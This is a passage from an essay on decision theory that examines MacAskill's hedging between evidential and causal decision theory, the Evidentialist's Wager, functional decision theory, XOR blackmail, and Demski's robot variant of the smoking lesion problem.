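In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016), which grew out of a chapter of his thesis, MacAskill takes a different approach. Intelligent people disagree about decision theory, so nobody should be certain of either theory. He proposes that we treat this uncertainty like any other and weigh each theory's score by our credence in the theory:

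Hedged score of act A = P(EDT) × EDT score of A + P(CDT) × CDT score of A

A theory you think is improbable can still determine what you should do if the stakes are much higher according to that theory. Robert Nozick considered a similar weighted sum in the 1990s, but his weights measure how much legitimate force each principle has, whereas MacAskill's are credences.

MacAskill's thesis motivates the rule with two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the gum seems crazy. In the second, the transparent box holds the wish, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a similar wish plus some gum. Here, leaving the transparent box seems crazy. EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two, but almost everything is at stake according to EDT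 in the first case and according to CDT in the second. MacAskill concludes that we are hedging between the two theories.

He explains both the smoking lesion and the Psychopath Button by comparing how much you lose by choosing wrongly according to EDT with how much you lose according to CDT. He would be roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,000,000, so he puts the ratio for Newcomb's problem at 99 to 1. For the lesion case, he supposes that a typical smoker would accept up to about a 10% chance of moving from the low-risk group for lung cancer to the high-risk group, which gives a ratio of about 10 to 1. For the button, the ratio is above 99 to 1, because Paul would presumably not accept even a 1% risk of death to get rid of psychopaths. On this account, we favour smoking because comparatively little is at stake according to EDT, and we refuse to press the button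 because much more is at stake.

The intuitions should then change with the stakes, and MacAskill finds that his own do. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and wants a cigarette only on a whim. MacAskill thinks she clearly shouldn't smoke, although some causalists told him she should. In a study he ran with several colleagues, people were also more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

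Sensitivity to stakes may also come from a lingering suspicion that the cigarette somehow causes the flames, in which case CDT would advise against smoking it too. MacAskill replies that he would still take one box if the gum were replaced by ten thousand children's lives. But a little over a 1% suspicion that his choice affects the opaque box would justify that choice, and it is hard to be sure that so small a doubt isn't influencing one's intuitions.

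### Do the numbers fit the intuitions?

The rule recommends the option EDT favors when credence in EDT exceeds the CDT gap divided by the sum of the two gaps. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion case, refraining is better by 979,000 according to EDT, and smoking is better by 1,000 according to CDT. The rule therefore recommends refraining if credence in EDT is above 1,000 ÷ 980,000, or about 0.1%.

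| Case | EDT gap compared with CDT gap | Credence in EDT above which its advice wins |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, MacAskill's estimate | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Smoking lesion, MacAskill's estimate | about 10 to 1 | about 9% |
| Psychopath Button, MacAskill's estimate | more than 99 to 1 | less than 1% |
| Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs | 979 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs | 979 to 1 | 0.1% |
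| Murder Lesion, with the figures above | 4.8 to 1 | 17% |

On MacAskill's estimates, someone with a credence in EDT between 1% and 9% would take one box, smoke and not press the button. But with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the payoff ratio is the same in Newcomb's problem and the lesion case, so MacAskill's rule gives the same advice in both. Stakes therefore can't explain why people disagree much more about Newcomb's problem than about smoking. MacAskill could say that readers ignore the stipulated payoffs and imagine an ordinary smoker. That is plausible, but under his rule a reader who did take in the numbers should decide against smoking unless she is at least 99.9% sure that EDT is wrong.

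Murder Lesion creates a difficulty in the other direction. Someone with 5% credence in EDT would shoot on these figures, although intuitively Mary shouldn't. MacAskill grants that the case is less convincing than the button case, and a different correlation would change the ratio. Still, the stakes seem to be only part of the explanation. Many people also notice that smoking does no harm while pressing the button may kill Paul, and they may be responding directly to that difference.

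Hedging is also unnecessary in the lesion case if the tickle defense works, because both theories then tell the woman to smoke.

### Why MacAskill thinks that hedging supports CDT

If a 2% credence in EDT is enough to make one-boxing the better choice, then finding one-boxing attractive is hardly evidence that EDT is true. MacAskill suggests a fairer test with equal stakes, in which the transparent box holds $10 and the opaque one holds either $20 or nothing. With a perfect predictor, EDT then favours one box by $10 and CDT favours two boxes by $10. MacAskill, who used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no inclination to take one box in this case. He starts to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the transparent one.

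He also tries to turn the "why aren't you rich?" argument against evidentialists. The hedging rule can be causal or evidential, and only the evidential version treats your choice as evidence about which theory is true. Sophie faces a Newcomb problem in which each box can save lives. She has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. According to EDT, taking one box is worth 2 million lives and taking both is worth 1 million. According to CDT, because she begins almost certain that both boxes are full, taking one is worth 2 million and taking both is worth 3 million. If she hedges causally, she values taking both at 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million, just below the 2 million for one box, so she takes one.

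But Sophie thinks that what typical people do in these problems is evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is typical. If she took both boxes, her credence in CDT would rise to 60%. An evidential hedger therefore values taking both boxes at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million, takes both, and can expect to save about a million fewer lives than the causal hedger. She chooses partly for the evidence her choice gives about which theory is correct, although her choice can't affect which one is. MacAskill infers that the correct hedging rule is causal. He counts this as some evidence for CDT, since it would be odd to combine a causal hedging rule with an evidential first-order theory. The inference is fairly weak, because it depends on an unusual belief about typical people, and an evidentialist could reject that belief without giving up EDT.

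### The Evidentialist's Wager

Hedging can also favour acting on EDT even when CDT is much more likely to be true. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues imagine an altruist who faces Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box certainly holds one dose, and the other holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take only that box. According to EDT, taking only that box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation than taking both. According to CDT, taking both saves one more. If her credence in EDT is only 1%, the rule still recommends taking both.

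The calculation changes if many other people reason as she does and face similar choices. Her taking one box is then evidence that they will too, and that they will find ten doses each. This raises the stakes according to EDT but not CDT, because she doesn't influence what they do. With a 1% credence in EDT, the EDT stakes need to be 11.25 times as large for one-boxing to be the better choice. If her choice raises the probability that each of the others takes one box by one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think there will probably be far more, citing an estimate that Earth could support 10^16 future lives. The argument requires an altruist because the extra doses go to strangers.

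Some of those people might tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they outnumber the people who tend to do the same, EDT will recommend taking both boxes, but the stakes will still be higher for EDT than for CDT. CDT would decide the matter only if the two groups were almost exactly balanced, which MacAskill and colleagues consider very unlikely. An infinite universe is harder to handle, since infinitely many people receive doses whatever she does. MacAskill and colleagues can still rank the outcomes by comparing expected value in larger and larger regions around her, but this conflicts with the principle that a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

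The Wager is compatible with MacAskill's earlier argument that our intuitions justify only a small credence in EDT, because the Wager requires only a small credence. An altruist could be almost convinced by CDT and still have to act like an evidentialist most of the time.

### Are the two theories' stakes comparable?

Both arguments assume that a point of utility counts equally on either theory. If the woman with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs rescaled the scores so that the gap between her options counted as 1 on each theory, she would follow the theory she thought more likely. With a 90% credence in CDT, she would smoke, so what she does can depend on the scale she chooses.

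MacAskill and colleagues have a good reason for using a common scale. EDT and CDT differ on which probabilities to use, not on how good the outcomes are, so a person's utilities should stay the same when she moves from one theory to the other. Moral theories are harder to compare because they differ on what is valuable. MacAskill and colleagues also answer the charge that their scale "stacks the deck" for EDT. They describe an altruist whose evil twin faces the same choice for half the money and gives it to a harmful cause. The stakes are then $4,800 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT, so the scale doesn't always favour EDT. They concede that such cases are rare.

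A common scale for the theories doesn't prove that anyone should hedge between them. To motivate hedging, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5 to read. Each theory by itself implies that you should save the money and choose at once, but with ten lives at stake, not buying the book would seem reckless. This supports taking the uncertainty seriously. But you could also be unsure about the hedging rule, then about the rule for handling that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues have no solution to this regress and consider it an open question whether people ought to hedge.

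### Should verdicts on cases decide between the theories?

Egan and MacAskill both treat intuitions about what to do as data that a good account should fit. One objection is that to judge that the woman should smoke is to judge that she has decisive reasons to, so the judgement depends on those reasons and can't be an additional one. It can only help us find the reasons, and here the likely one is that nobody should choose an act merely because it would be good news. We then have to ask whether that principle is convincing in its own right.

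Choosing between the theories is harder than it looks because people's intuitions seem to rely on different principles in different cases. Many people who would smoke in the smoking lesion problem would also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of themselves. The copy will do whatever they do, but they can't causally influence it, so cooperating looks like managing the news, just as not smoking does. If they can't explain why a logical connection should count when an ordinary correlation doesn't, they may have to give up one of the two verdicts.

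We usually trust intuition where people have learned whether their past guesses were right, and nobody has had such feedback about lesions or psychopath buttons. A strong intuition about these cases might still reflect a reason that nobody has put into words, but the lack of feedback weakens MacAskill's inference from his reluctance to take one box for $20 to a low credence in EDT. This problem affects the Wager less, because the Wager can start from whatever credence in EDT the arguments justify, although the case for hedging relies partly on intuitions about gum and time-travelling books.

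## Can one theory take one box and still smoke, and can the lesion case be repaired?

Someone who cooperates with an exact copy of herself but smokes in the lesion case has to explain why only one of the two correlations counts. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers an explanation: you should choose as if you were selecting the output of your decision procedure wherever something runs that procedure or accurately predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed FDT, argue that the same person can consistently take one box and smoke. Unlike the lesion, Newcomb's predictor has a model of how you decide, so if your reasoning led you to take both boxes, the model would reach the same choice.

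Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that the two systems behave alike because they compute the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not connected in this way. Buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. They think the link between smoking and cancer is merely statistical, like the matching colours.

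Even a causalist has reason to distinguish the two problems. Suppose that, before the predictor studies her, she can bind herself to take one box. She should do so, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. If she can also bind herself not to smoke, she shouldn't, because this wouldn't reduce her risk of cancer. The problems therefore differ even though their payoffs match. But a causalist can agree with all this and still take both boxes if she had no chance to bind herself in time.

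### How FDT scores smoking

The formula for FDT resembles the one for CDT:

FDT score of act A = the sum, over possible outcomes O, of P(O | do(my procedure outputs A)) × U(O)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one variable, updating whatever depends on it and leaving everything else unchanged. CDT sets the physical act, while FDT sets the output of the decision procedure that produces the act. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, sum this up as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." In Newcomb's problem, changing the output also changes the prediction, so FDT gives the same scores as EDT and recommends taking one box.

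For the lesion case, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at 1,000 and people without it value smoking at −1. The woman doesn't know which kind of person she is. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion, and q her credence that she would smoke if she didn't have it. If she does in fact love smoking, the scores are:

Smoking = p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

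Refraining = p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

The 10,000 and 990,000 are the values of a 1% and a 99% chance of avoiding cancer. Her procedure's output changes neither p nor q, so smoking is better by p × 1,000. If p is 50%, the difference is 500, compared with 1,000 under CDT. It is smaller because the procedure she is evaluating controls her act only if she has the lesion.

### A better test than the lesion?

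After this calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation, just as there was none among the thousand causalists who all smoked. An evidentialist would then have no reason to refrain. EDT goes wrong only if she knows neither her own desires nor that the people around her decide differently.

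They prefer a case called XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will respond by paying $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter.

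| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,000 | −1,001,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1,000,000 |

Given the letter, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are. EDT therefore scores paying at −1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000, and recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If 1% of houses are infested, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average and people who would refuse lose $10,000.

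The tickle defense doesn't help here, because however well the woman knows her own desires, once she has the letter, her paying is still evidence that the house has no termites. Whether ratification helps depends on the version. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't, but by Skyrms's definition paying isn't ratifiable, because once she supposes that she will pay, she is sure there are no termites and would do better to keep her money.

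In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory, and he knows that he always makes the same choice.

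Suppose 2,000 people are in John's position and the coin lands tails for half of them. If nobody pays, people who will be tortured see 1,800 red lights and the others see 200, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If everyone pays, the numbers are 1,890 and 290, and the chance falls to about 87%. EDT recommends paying because the lower chance is better news, although the same 1,000 people are tortured either way. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would probably change the recommendation, so their target is EDT in its classic form. The case is a more convincing objection to classic EDT than the smoking lesion, since John can know his desires perfectly and still get bad advice.

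### What does FDT recommend in Murder Lesion?

Murder Lesion again raises the problem of how a lesion could influence someone who follows a fixed procedure. Given the same beliefs and preferences, FDT always produces the same output, so a lesion can't change it. Soares and Levinstein conclude that the story is incomplete and suggest one way to complete it, in which some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. The others do what FDT recommends. If 20% of them have the lesion, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 to them and not shooting is worth 0, so FDT recommends shooting.

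Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to the people who shoot automatically. Still, Egan's example relied on the intuition that Mary shouldn't shoot. For the Psychopath Button, they give the intuitive answer, reasoning that being a psychopath is partly a matter of what your decision procedure would choose. They acknowledge that the button case could instead be modeled like Murder Lesion. FDT's advice therefore depends on how the trait and the choice are connected, which Egan's stories don't specify.

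### Where does a lesion end and a predictor begin?

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the distinction behind FDT's treatment of smoking. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also, by some blind process, puts money in the opaque box. This case has the same structure as the lesion case, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent examines people for the condition and fills the boxes of those who have it. Followers of FDT would presumably call this agent a predictor and take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that an agent's involvement should matter so much. One can also imagine a series of agents who understand less and less of what they are doing. FDT's advice would have to change abruptly at some point in the series.

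A predictor also doesn't need to model anyone's reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could recommend two boxes in such cases. This reply is consistent, and it would also cover the agent who only checks for a physical condition. But as MacAskill points out, the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor predicts. If FDT recommends one box only when she models your reasoning, many people who wanted a theory that takes one box will be disappointed.

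Even when she does, it may be unclear whether she is running your procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill doubts that there is any further fact about which function a physical process computes.

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, raises a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. FDT requires you to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and there is no good model of how to suppose something impossible. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On that approach, if FDT recommended two boxes,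 the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people can often tell when someone is predicting them. This is some help to an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but it isn't a general method. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out what depends on a procedure is perhaps FDT's largest open problem. Soares and Levinstein likewise admit they have no full theory of when two procedures are similar enough.

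There is also disagreement about whether FDT does better in practice. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having a child will make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have one. A follower of CDT would have a happier life. In MacAskill's more extreme Bomb case, you can either pay $100 for an empty box or take a free one that you can see contains a bomb, which will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to pay. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, because people with that policy almost always find no bomb and save $100.

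Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how people behave and not on which theory they follow. They have no precise definition of fairness. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories, there is a case where the first does better on average and another where the second does. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment. That would fit the example of the causalist who gladly binds herself to take one box. FDT has no advantage over CDT in the smoking lesion problem itself, since both recommend smoking.

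### Robots that don't know what they want

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski set out to strengthen the lesion case so that the correlation would survive even if everyone followed EDT. His agents are robots. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another combines those beliefs with its utility function to choose an act. The first part has no information about the utility function and can't observe the second part at work. A robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, which rules out the tickle defense.

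Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke, and no others. The robots know all this except which type they are. Each robot also acts at random on rare occasions, so both acts always have a nonzero probability and EDT can evaluate them.

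Suppose first that all the robots follow EDT and smoke only at random. Smoking is then no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so smoke-lovers would prefer to smoke. But if they all smoked and the others didn't, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, and they would prefer to refrain. They settle between these extremes. A commenter on Demski's post worked out where, and checked the answer with a simulation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and n is below 90%, smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as random exploration alone would make them:

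k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

When n is one half, k is 1.5. If random exploration makes one robot in 1,000 smoke, 1.5 smoke-lovers in 1,000 will smoke. The chance of destruction given smoking is then 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, so smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover. Nearly all robots refrain, so the chance of destruction given refraining is about 50%, and refraining is also worth −50. The other robots value smoking at −61, so they refrain.

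This looks like a mistake, because the hunter destroys smoke-lovers whether or not they smoke. Those that refrain get −100, and those that smoke get −90. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT smoke. The example answers Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about the original, since robots that all follow EDT still produce a correlation, though a slight one.

It also isn't solved by updatelessness, which does solve XOR blackmail. An updateless agent picks a whole policy before making any observations. Before any letter arrives, a woman's policy about letters is no evidence about termites, so an updateless evidentialist plans to refuse to pay. Demski had thought XOR blackmail was the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but it gives no reason to prefer CDT if agents should be updateless anyway. Choosing earlier doesn't help the robots, because their problem isn't caused by an observation.

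Demski calls the robots badly designed, but thinks they may be a reasonable model of how people can be ignorant of their own values.

### Does the repaired case favour CDT?

Another commenter on Demski's post showed that the same kind of ignorance can count against CDT. In this version, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed, but −90 to one that survives, because it later makes the robot terribly ill. Smoking is worth −100 to any other robot, and not smoking is worth 0 to all of them. A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of destruction, so it scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and refrains. One that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it scores smoking at about 10 and smokes. This is the better choice, because the hunter will destroy the robot.

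A third commenter defended CDT by retelling the story with a magic sword, which helps good people do heroic things but makes evil people itch for life. If you can't tell which you are, and half of society is evil, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. You might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that you are good, but the robots can't observe their own reactions. This is a fair defence of CDT's caution. It also makes EDT's success look accidental, since the robot gets the right answer from a preference it doesn't know it has.

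The commenter who reversed the case thought that the real fault lay in the calculation, which mixes two utility functions. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it isn't one, but even then it values smoking as a smoke-lover would. If it used the right utility function for each possibility, all the robots would calculate the same scores and make the same choice, and their choices would no longer be evidence of their type. In Demski's original case, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining would be worth −50, so EDT would recommend smoking. (Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation mixes utility functions in the same way, but the affected term is the same for both acts and cancels out.)

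The charge is largely right, though it doesn't make the example worthless. People sometimes act on desires they don't know they have, and Lewis wanted decision theory to advise them too. But if the agent's beliefs and preferences don't fit together, it is hard to tell whether the bad result comes from EDT or from the design of the example.

### Is self-knowledge enough to make the theories agree?

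Demski then argued that CDT and EDT agree for agents with enough self-knowledge. Suppose an agent chooses a probability for each act, such as a 10% chance of smoking, and then acts at random with those probabilities. If she knows which probabilities she chose, and nothing else influences the act, then she learns from smoking only how the random draw came out, and nothing about the lesion. The two theories therefore give the same scores. This resembles the tickle defense, except that she needs to know only what she has decided, not why.

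The argument assumes that her random draw is independent of everything else that matters. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls this the hardest assumption to accept. A lesion that made her hand reach for a cigarette after she had decided would violate it, and so would a predictor who could foresee the draw. Demski also tries to justify the agreement by appealing to learning, since an agent who repeats an act should notice if its results differ from her predictions. But experience can't correct her predictions about acts she never takes. In XOR blackmail, someone who always refuses and someone who always pays can both predict their own results correctly and still disagree about what to do. Demski thinks updateless choice should settle that case.

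Demski also gives a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against a CDT whose expectations differ from EDT's. In the example, the robots from the original case follow CDT, so smoke-lovers smoke and the others don't. Before choosing, a robot is almost certain that it will be destroyed if it smokes. It will therefore pay a tiny fee for the right to buy a bet for 0.9 if it smokes. The bet pays 1 if the robot is destroyed. When choosing, the robot follows CDT in using its unconditional credence of 50% that it will be destroyed, so it will agree to sell the bet back for 0.6 as part of choosing to smoke. It loses 0.3 and the fee if it smokes, and only the fee if it doesn't.

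In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski notes that the possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable, and is unsure how much weight such arguments deserve. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book. These results show that CDT can value the same bet inconsistently over time. The robot in this example loses 0.3 on the bets but gains 10 by smoking, so the results don't show that a smoke-lover should refrain.
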